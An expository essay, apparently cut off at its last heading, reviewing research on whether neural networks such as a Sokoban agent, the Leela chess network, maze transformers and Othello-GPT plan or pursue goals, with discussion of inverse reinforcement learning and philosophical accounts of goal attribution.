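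Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals, but it requires the agent's behaviour as well as a model. Even then, several goals can often explain the same behaviour. A robot that rolls to its dock every evening might be seeking the electricity or the warm corner where the dock stands. Moving the dock would help distinguish these goals. More generally, Richens and colleagues note that fully determining an agent's reward function requires knowing its optimal policy in several different environments.

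## Do networks with a probed world model use it to plan?

To show that a network plans, researchers have to find representations of moves or situations that haven't happened yet, find signs that the network evaluates them, and show that editing these representations changes its present action. Reading a board from the network's activations isn't enough. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban meets these three conditions fairly well, and a strong chess network meets most of them. Networks trained on mazes use an internal map, but nobody has shown that they search it.

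Predicting a network's future moves with a probe isn't enough to show that the network plans. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always turns left at walls. Its position then determines its next ten movements, and a probe could learn to predict them even if the robot represents nothing beyond the next turn.

### Routes in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, on 8×8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The network has no built-in dynamics model.

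The network's architecture suits planning. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and these carry over from one move to the next. The layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would plan square by square, so for each square they probed for the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either label could also be "never". For a box two squares to the left of its target, the push label would be "right" for both the box's square and the square between it and the target. They got the labels by letting the agent play each level to the end and recording what it did.

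A linear probe that used only the 32 numbers at a square predicted these labels far better than a linear probe given the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square. But the raw-board probe is a weak baseline, because a linear probe can't do much route-finding. The scores alone don't rule out something like the robot that always turns left.

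The way the predictions develop is more informative. Drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the obvious first route is impossible and the arrows move to a longer one. In others, the network changes which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though the evidence here is a set of selected examples.

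They also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose with the number of ticks. Since the labels record what the agent eventually did, this shows that the decoded plan came closer to its later behaviour, not necessarily that the plan got better. Extra time also lets the agent solve more levels, which it wouldn't do if the agent followed a fixed rule for turning at walls. This benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the probes began to work well. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 4.7% in the solve rate for this type of network when it receives the first board ten times before acting.

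### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. In one set of levels, the agent could take either of two paths to the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box to its target along either of two routes. Without intervention, the agent chose the shorter option.

The edit added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short way. It also added a direction of movement at the start of the long way until the agent had made the first move or push along it. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long way. The table gives the percentage of successes in 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five probes. For comparison, the researchers used random directions of similar length.

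| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance along the short way can push the agent off it. Their success varied greatly from one random probe to another. Edits along the probe directions still did much better in every layer. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long way, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changes to the long way. This is good evidence that the edits changed a plan and not just the next movement.

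### How the routes grow

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a separately trained network of the same design and found that the plan is even easier to read than the probes suggested. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. They found 59 channels that carry such routes. Erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

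Editing these channels directly also worked better than editing along probe directions. Edits meant to change the agent's action succeeded 86.3% of the time when made to the box channels, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a plan well without reliably identifying where the network stores it.

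The routes grow through kernels, small grids of weights that the network applies at every square. One kind copies a "box right" activation to the next square on the right, where the box would be after the push. Another copies it to the left, to extend a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the route until the route fades and another can replace it. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and usually the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, one quickly suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

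These kernels are part of a dynamics model, because they encode how a push changes a box's position. The theorems about capable agents imply only that such information can be recovered from behaviour, whereas here we can point to the weights that hold it. The kernels also work on boards much larger than the 10×10 ones the network trained on. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened them by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40×40 board. The kernels apply across the whole board, unlike the rules found in Othello-GPT, which are tied to particular squares. Some of this generality comes from the architecture, which forces the network to use the same weights everywhere.

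The network's evaluation of routes is cruder than the training reward. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the route channels don't record a route's length. The agent favours short routes mainly because they connect box and target sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal search. There is good evidence for the search, but finding a search that leads to the marked targets isn't enough to show that the network has a goal in a stronger sense.

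### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, so that it chooses a move in a single pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. Unlike Othello-GPT, it receives the current board as input.

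Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't, each with one best line of play. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If Leela works out this line before moving the knight, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of move even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

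To find out, they made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they copied the activations at one square from the altered puzzle into Leela's run on the original and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the correct first move.

In the middle layers, the third move's target square had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. In later layers, the effect shifted to the first move's target square.

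An attention head in layer 12 helps explain the shift. It often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set that link, one of 4,096 in the head, to zero. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all the other links in the head.

Other heads follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to use information about what a rook could do after moving to h4, which is close to predicting the result of an action.

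Given the first move's target square, a probe on Leela identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The 92% figure covers only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, so the probe's accuracy in ordinary play may differ. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

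*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that the chess network Leela plans ahead. In positions where Leela gave about equal probability to two first moves, disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. The paper also found effects from the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. The size of these effects depended strongly on the type of position.

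Cruz acknowledges that these results can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. An experienced player may recognise the knight sacrifice as a pattern in which h4 is the key square, without working through the moves. Leela's heads could have learned many such patterns. The experiments on piece movements make pattern matching less likely to be the whole explanation, but nobody has described Leela's algorithm in as much detail as is available for Sokoban.

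### When the look-ahead loses

Leela sometimes favours the correct move in an earlier layer but not in its final output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles where this happened. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in them, including the link between future squares, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

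The final choice was usually a quieter, safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues edited layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the same edit led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had missed before and miss 129 it had solved. Those 129 show that the caution is sometimes useful, but it also overrides the look-ahead when it shouldn't. A network can therefore compute a plan that affects its output and still act against that plan, so finding the plan isn't enough to predict the action.

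The training target doesn't explain these failures. Leela's network learns to match how often an explicit search tries each move, and on these puzzles that search would put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Look-ahead is less surprising in Leela than in the Sokoban network, though, because Leela learned from the results of a planner, while the Sokoban network learned only from rewards.

### Mazes with a map but no demonstrated search

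Maze transformers resemble Othello-GPT more closely, because they have to build their world model from a list. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer the open connections of a maze in random order, then a start and a target, and it had to write out the path between them. Linear probes recovered the layout of the whole maze from the activations at a single token, just before the path began.

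The study's better network wrote exactly the right path for 82.4% of unseen 6×6 mazes of the kind it had trained on. Its paths reached the target in 99.2% of these mazes but kept to open passages in only 84.0%, so at least 15% of the paths reached the target by going through a wall. The study didn't test whether the network uses the map that the probes found.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two new networks and used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections in the maze. Switching on the feature for a missing connection could make the network take a path through the new opening. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In one network, additions worked in 35% of cases. Removals never worked in that network because testing them required describing a maze with an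 extra connection, and the network couldn't handle the longer input.

These edits show that the map is causal, but not how the network gets from the map to a path. It might follow branches ahead to find which one reaches the target, or choose each step by some simpler measure of closeness. Both kinds of solution occur in related tasks, so solving a maze isn't by itself evidence of search. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found a transformer that traces paths through trees step by step across its layers, and *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes one that finds shortest paths using distances between learned vectors.

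### Which parts occur together

| Network | Present state | Effects of actions | Future moves | Comparison of alternatives | Edits that change its moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | inferred from moves | flips from the latest move | not shown | not shown | to the board |
| Maze transformers | inferred from a list | not shown | not shown | not shown | to the map |
| Leela | given | partly, in attention heads | up to the seventh | some evidence | to future squares |
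| Sokoban network | given | partly, in kernels | whole routes | routes suppress each other | to the routes |

Othello-GPT needs only the current board to predict legal moves. One version was trained on random games, in which the next move doesn't depend on what happens later, so looking ahead wouldn't improve its predictions. Its accurate model of the board therefore gives no reason to expect that it plans.

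The Sokoban network has the most complete path from predicted consequences to action, but it receives the whole board at every step. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings would have to infer the hidden situation and plan from it, and nobody has shown that any of these networks does both. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan, although *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for plans in a language model agent.

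In all the planning and maze studies, the researchers knew in advance what each network was trained to achieve. They had rewarded the Sokoban network for getting boxes onto targets, Leela had learned from a search for winning moves, and the maze networks had learned from shortest paths to a named square. Jenner and colleagues could look at h4 because they knew the winning line, and Bush and colleagues could design a worse route because they knew what counted as a solution. The Sokoban probes depended less on this knowledge, since their labels came from what the agent later did. Researchers could train such probes on an agent with an unknown goal, though the probes would show where the agent was going and not necessarily why.

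## Can a network model a world without pursuing a goal in it?

A network can model a world in detail without pursuing any outcome in it. The clearest example is the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games. It tracks the board almost perfectly, but nothing in its training favoured winning over losing.

### Othello without winning

Corners are valuable in Othello because a disc in a corner can never lie between two others, so no one can flip it. A strong player usually takes a corner when one is available, while a random player takes it no more often than any other legal move. A network trained on random games therefore learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as Singh and colleagues describe. If there are eight legal moves, including one corner, the ideal prediction is 12.5% for each.

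Training even discourages the network from favouring the better move. The network's loss on a move is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that move. When eight moves are equally likely, giving each the same probability results in an average loss of $\ln 8\approx 2.08$. Giving the corner 30% and the other seven moves 10% each would raise the average to 2.17.

The random games don't determine what counts as winning. Suppose the rules gave victory to the player with fewer discs. The legal moves would be the same, so random players would produce the same lists of moves and training would produce the same network. Adding up the probe's outputs would show which player has more discs, but no probe of the board could show which rule decides the winner.

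This network even has a better board model than the copy that Li and colleagues trained on championship games, whose players were presumably trying to win. But the championship set was also far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show that strategy interferes with modelling the board.

### One chess board for weak and strong play

Karvonen suspected that the small dataset was the problem and tested this with chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Their only task was to predict the next character of the written game. Linear probes on the larger network identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. When he erased a piece from the larger network's board state, 92% of its moves were legal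 on the edited board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

A network can better predict a human player's next move if it can estimate how strong the player is. Stronger chess players have higher Elo ratings. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

He then averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones to get a skill direction. He added or subtracted this direction while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at its weakest setting (a rating of about 1300). Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the network's score as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win.

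| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the skill direction more than doubles the larger network's score after random moves, so bad positions aren't the only reason the scores are low. Karvonen suggests that the network continues a clumsy game the way weak players would. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

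Almost any strong disturbance makes a network play worse, so the drop when Karvonen subtracted the direction is weaker evidence than the improvement when he added it. He also kept the edits small enough that over 98% of moves remained legal, so the network's representation of the board must have stayed reasonably intact.

The same weights and much the same board state can therefore produce a player that scores 72% or one that scores 12%. Anyone who takes the accurate board model as a sign that the network aims to win has to explain why the same model also supports play that mostly loses. But weak players generally want to win too, so poor play doesn't show that the network lacks that aim. Karvonen's result shows that a board model doesn't determine how well the moves serve a given aim, but it doesn't settle whether the model determines the aim itself.

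In some chess networks, this separation is part of the design. Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players in any of 11 rating categories. One part of the network extracts features from the board, and the chosen rating changes how later layers process those features (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). Its successor, Maia-3, represents the rating as a point on a straight line between a learned "weak" vector and a learned "strong" one. The weak vector's share at rating $k$ is $(5000-k)/5000$, or 76% for a player rated 1200 and 58% for one rated 2100 (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026).

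### Four kinds of player on one Othello board

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin varied which corner of the board the players favoured, which is closer to an aim. He generated 5 million Othello games, each with one favoured corner. The players chose the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. With eight legal moves, an ideal predictor would assign a probability of 82.5% to the preferred move and 2.5% to each of the others. If the players favoured a different corner, the 82.5% would shift to a different move on the same board.

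A network trained on these games still made legal moves 98.6% of the time in ordinary random games, and linear probes still read its board state accurately. In one example, Baldwin flipped the disc on C2 in that board state, and the network still preferred the top left corner.

Changing the preference without changing the board was harder. A probe identified the bias with 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games. Discs pile up near the favoured corner, so the bias can mostly be inferred from the board itself. Baldwin's edits to the bias sometimes changed the network's first choice but never fully removed the old preference. They also disturbed the board state, which later layers restored.

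The board and the preference are therefore separate facts about a game, but the network might not store them in separate directions. The preference is only a rule for picking moves, and a network can follow such a rule without pursuing an outcome.

### Why any goal fits the same model

A decision problem combines an environment's dynamics with a reward function, which scores states or actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start with everything except the reward and note that other researchers call this a "world-model". Adding any reward function to it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged.

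Suppose two agents move in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left. A step left from cell $x$ leads to cell $x-1$, a step right leads to $x+1$, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The first agent is rewarded at cell 1 and the second at cell 5. Each is a network that stores its position as an activation $h=x$, predicts where each step would lead, and takes the step that ends nearer its rewarded cell. The two networks can be identical except for one stored number, the position of the rewarded cell, which is 1 in the first and 5 in the second.

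A probe that outputs $h$ gives the correct position every time on both networks. A probe for the result of each step can do equally well on both, so even a perfect dynamics model isn't enough to determine which way an agent is heading.

Probing for something that sounds more like a goal, such as the agent's distance from its rewarded cell, doesn't help much. That distance is $x-1$ for the first agent and $5-x$ for the second. A linear probe can compute either one from $h$, so a probe for "distance from the left end" also scores perfectly on the agent heading right. The agents differ in which distance they use to choose a step, and a probe score doesn't measure that.

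By this argument, a world model doesn't logically determine a goal, though the two may still be related in practice. An agent that always heads left rarely visits cell 5 and may learn little about it. A network that can't distinguish cell 3 from cell 4 can't aim to stop in cell 3. Gaps in a world model can therefore rule out some goals, but an accurate model of the whole corridor is compatible with all of them.

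### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Even inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the agent's behaviour as well as a world model, often can't single out one goal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this problem degeneracy. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much remains undetermined for agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In their setting, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. When each step has a certain result and the bonus has a weight of 1, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are

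$$f(s,a)=\ln \pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. The function $v$ gives the total value the agent can expect from each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that any choice of $v$ gives a reward function for which the observed policy is optimal.

Suppose an agent in the corridor steps right 90% of the time in every cell, and $\gamma=0.9$. If $v=0$ everywhere, the reward is −0.11 for each step right and −2.30 for each step left, so the agent simply prefers stepping right. If $v(x)=2x$, the rewards are quite different.

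| Cell | Reward for stepping left | Reward for stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.71 |
| 2 | −0.10 | −1.51 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −1.31 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

In cells 2 to 4, this agent gets more immediate reward for stepping left. It goes right because pushing against the wall in cell 5 gives a reward of 0.89 every time. In cell 3, stepping right has a total value of $-1.31+0.9\times 8=5.89$, and stepping left has a total value of $0.10+0.9\times 4=3.70$. The difference of about 2.2 gives odds of nine to one for stepping right, the same as the observed odds.

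The corridor has ten rewards to determine, one for each of two steps in each of five cells. The policy gives only five independent numbers, since the two probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. The five numbers left free are the values of $v$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. It adds that behaviour leaves the rewards undetermined in situations the agent never reaches.

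More varied observations can help tell the two agents apart. If both cared only about immediate reward ($\gamma=0$), the first would still step right 90% of the time in cell 3, but the second would step left about 80% of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine its reward up to a constant.

However, this assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a reward into a policy a planner, and show that any reward fits any policy if one may choose the planner. For an agent that always steps right, these three explanations all fit:

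| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| zero everywhere | always steps right, whatever the reward |
| 1 for stepping right, 0 for stepping left | picks the step with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for stepping right, 0 for stepping left | picks the step with the lowest immediate reward |

Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't identify the goal behind it. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program's length, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that identifying the goal requires assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. They call part of their argument semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language.

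Their argument is about behaviour, but researchers can also examine how a neural network produces its behaviour. Finding that the network picks the action with the highest internal score, or that it ignores such a score, would help decide between these explanations. But a more accurate probe for the world model wouldn't help, because both papers already assume that the environment's dynamics are known exactly.

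### Is prediction itself the goal?

Othello-GPT could be said to have a goal, which is to predict moves. The Gradient's essay on the network refers to its "goal, to make legal moves". This view is partly right, because training selected the weights for accurate prediction. That explains much about the network, including why, after an edit, it makes moves that are legal on the new board.

Accurate prediction is the objective of the training process, but the trained network need not represent that objective or choose outputs to achieve it. Suppose the network's own moves are played. It can predict the next move with no loss if only one is legal, but if ten are equally likely, its average loss is at least $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. A network that pursued low loss would therefore favour moves that leave few legal replies. Othello-GPT instead spreads its probability roughly evenly over the legal moves.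 Favouring moves with few replies could not have lowered its loss in training, because the next position always came from a recorded game, whatever the network had predicted.

Even if we call prediction a goal, it isn't a goal about the board, because it favours no position over another. We could equally attribute the same goal to any sequence model, whatever world that model represents.

### When someone plays the predicted moves

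A stronger objection is that a network trained to predict people who pursue goals may behave as if it pursued them too. Karvonen's larger network was trained only to predict characters, but when someone plays its moves on a real board, it scores about 70% against Stockfish's weakest setting. An opponent would be wise to treat it as a player trying to win. The objection is correct that training on prediction doesn't rule out goal-directed behaviour.

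That behaviour, however, comes from the games the network learned to predict, and a board model alone doesn't produce it. Playing out the predictions of the Othello-GPT trained on random games would produce more random games, even though that network tracks the board very accurately.

The chess network's apparent aim also depends on the game so far. A person who wants to win usually looks for the best move even after a terrible opening. Karvonen's network seems to continue a terrible opening with more weak moves, although it can play much better when he adds the skill direction. If it has an aim, the aim is something like "continue as these players would", which leads to winning moves only when the players seem strong.

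## What must be added to a world model before a goal can be attributed?

A world model supplies the beliefs in a goal attribution. We still need evidence that the system prefers some outcome, and that it acts because of that preference and those beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone can provide this evidence. Psychologists who study animals take a more practical approach, using two experiments to distinguish acting for a goal from acting out of habit.

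### What the beliefs contribute

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner rolls into the hall every evening. If its stored floor plan puts the charging dock in the hall, it may be going there to recharge. Recharging is a poor explanation if the plan puts the dock in the kitchen, even if the dock is actually in the hall. The same movement can be evidence for different goals, depending on what the robot believes, so a probe that reads the floor plan can rule some goals out.

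Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call beliefs, desires and actions an "intentional triad". Knowing two of them often lets us work out the third, as with a model, a goal and a policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer's predictions of an AI system are limited by not knowing its beliefs. Their observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and has seen what follows from each of its possible decisions in one environment. The system predicts those results correctly and picks the decision it expects to be best. The observer must then predict its next choice after the environment changes.

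In their example, the AI chooses between two treatments. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients become healthy with treatment 1, and half do with treatment 0. A third of the other patients become healthy, whichever treatment they get. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observer's data but make different predictions for these new patients. The table gives the share that each model predicts will be healthy.

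| Environment and internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, either model | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| With second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| With second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | 0 |

The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients who already had good blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 is ahead by 20 points (counted as a share of all patients). The observer has never seen what happens when the other 60% have good blood pressure, so the AI could expect anything for them. The advantage it expects from treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 points to 20 + 60 = 80 points. If 90% of patients had started with good blood pressure, and each treatment worked as well for them as for the 40%, the range would be 35 to 55 points and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

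Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best possible result is worse than another decision's worst possible result. Watching the AI in more environments narrows the range of possible results. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know what change the AI believes has occurred, the observer can't rule out any decision.

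The range is even wider if the observer is unsure of the goal. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the official measure counts a patient as healthy. The guaranteed lower limit then drops from −40 to −64 points. If the two measures could be unrelated, the observer can learn nothing about the choice from behaviour in the original environment.

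A probe might help, but finding a state model would not be enough, because both internal models represent a patient's current blood pressure correctly and differ only about what would happen if a drug changed it. The observer needs the AI's dynamics model, including its beliefs about cause and effect. Even then, the observer must already know the AI's goal to make the prediction.

### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

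*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat a system as a rational agent and see whether this lets us predict what it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 guide, *What does ChatGPT want?*, applies the view to ChatGPT. For an interpretationist, the robot has the goal of recharging if that goal predicts its movements, including when someone rearranges the furniture. Evidence about the robot's internals is useful but not essential for attributing the goal.

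This view is attractive mainly because it matches how we already attribute goals. People did this successfully long before anyone could examine a brain, and the view doesn't require a person, a crow and a computer program to be built alike. Its standard is also low enough that, as Lederman and Mahowald emphasise, very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires in this sense, without any assumption that they are conscious or intelligent.

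MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given outcome than by guessing at random. Let $U$ be the utility of the outcome, and let the system choose one of $N$ actions in situation $s$. A system that pursues $U$ with some degree of competence should follow

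$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]\big),$$

where $\beta=0$ means choosing at random and a larger $\beta$ means choosing the best action more reliably. For a single decision, the goal-directedness of the actual policy $\pi$ towards $U$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\ln\tfrac1N\Big].$$

For example, suppose a mouse can go left or right, smells cheese on one side and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\ln\frac12=-0.69$ for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and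 colleagues suggest adding a minus sign in such cases if one wants to distinguish pursuing from avoiding.

The score depends heavily on which variables we consider. If we treat the Othello-GPT trained on random games as choosing among the legal moves, it scores about zero for every outcome, including winning, because it gives those moves roughly equal probability. If we instead treat it as choosing among all 60 squares in its vocabulary, with the goal of naming a legal one, it scores about $\ln 60-\ln 8\approx 2.0$ when there are eight legal moves, which is nearly half the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, noting that any deterministic policy looks fully directed towards its own actions if we allow utilities over actions. They therefore don't think scoring a language model on its own text would be very informative.

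The measure also cannot always separate a goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse can affect whether it gets the cheese only by reaching a particular square, its score for the square will be at least as high as its score for the cheese. We would have to move the cheese to find out which one the mouse wants.

A common objection to interpretationism is that a system, such as a giant lookup table, could produce the right behaviour with nothing goal-like inside. Smith and colleagues note that a table of all a language model's responses would be too large to exist, so an interpretationist can reply that any real table would fail in unfamiliar situations. This reply is reasonable, but the medical example shows that we often can't predict behaviour in such situations from past behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues expect that understanding a network's internal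 algorithm could identify goals that hold up better in new situations, though they consider behavioural measures more practical for now.

### Goals as something inside the system

On a representational view, a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that stands for the outcome and helps to drive its actions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) takes a related approach to beliefs and desires, examining both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. The best argument for this kind of view is that an internal state can explain why predictions based on a goal keep working. If the robot stores the dock as its destination and steers by it, we have a reason to expect it to find the dock after someone has moved the sofa.

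In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) explains that researchers would have to find both parts of a propositional attitude, which are a content, such as "the robot is in its dock", and an attitude towards that content, such as believing, wanting or merely supposing it. The content alone isn't enough, because an AI system that represents a war may believe that one has started or may be trying to start one. Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system would record a network's attitudes over time. In his example, the log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

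According to Chalmers, most theories of what an internal state represents rely on evidence about information (what the state correlates with) and use (how the state affects later processing and behaviour). Probes provide the first kind of evidence and interventions the second. He reads the Othello probes as evidence that the network has attitudes that model the board, and thinks the interventions strengthen the case. These attitudes resemble beliefs. His rough principle for desire, which is based on use, is that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

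Suppose a probe decodes "in the dock" from the robot's activations while the robot is in the hall. The robot might mistakenly represent itself as docked, or it might represent the dock as its destination. We can tell which by how the state affects the robot's movement. The robot should stay still if the state represents its current location, and keep moving until it reaches the dock if the state represents its destination.

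Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from lasting ones, which it would hold in its weights. A lasting goal is harder to probe for than a board state, because a probe learns from contrasting cases, such as positions in which E4 is black and positions in which it is white. If a network has the same goal on every input, there is no contrast to learn from. Researchers would have to compare several networks, or study one whose goal changes with its instructions.

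The main difficulty for the representational view is that a system might pursue an outcome without representing it anywhere. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Each attack may result from a separate search through possible moves, with no internal feature for "discovered attack". An opponent could still predict the program well by expecting discovered attacks. This might count as a desire under Chalmers's principle about action, but not under a strict representational view.

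### Doubts that there is anything objective to measure

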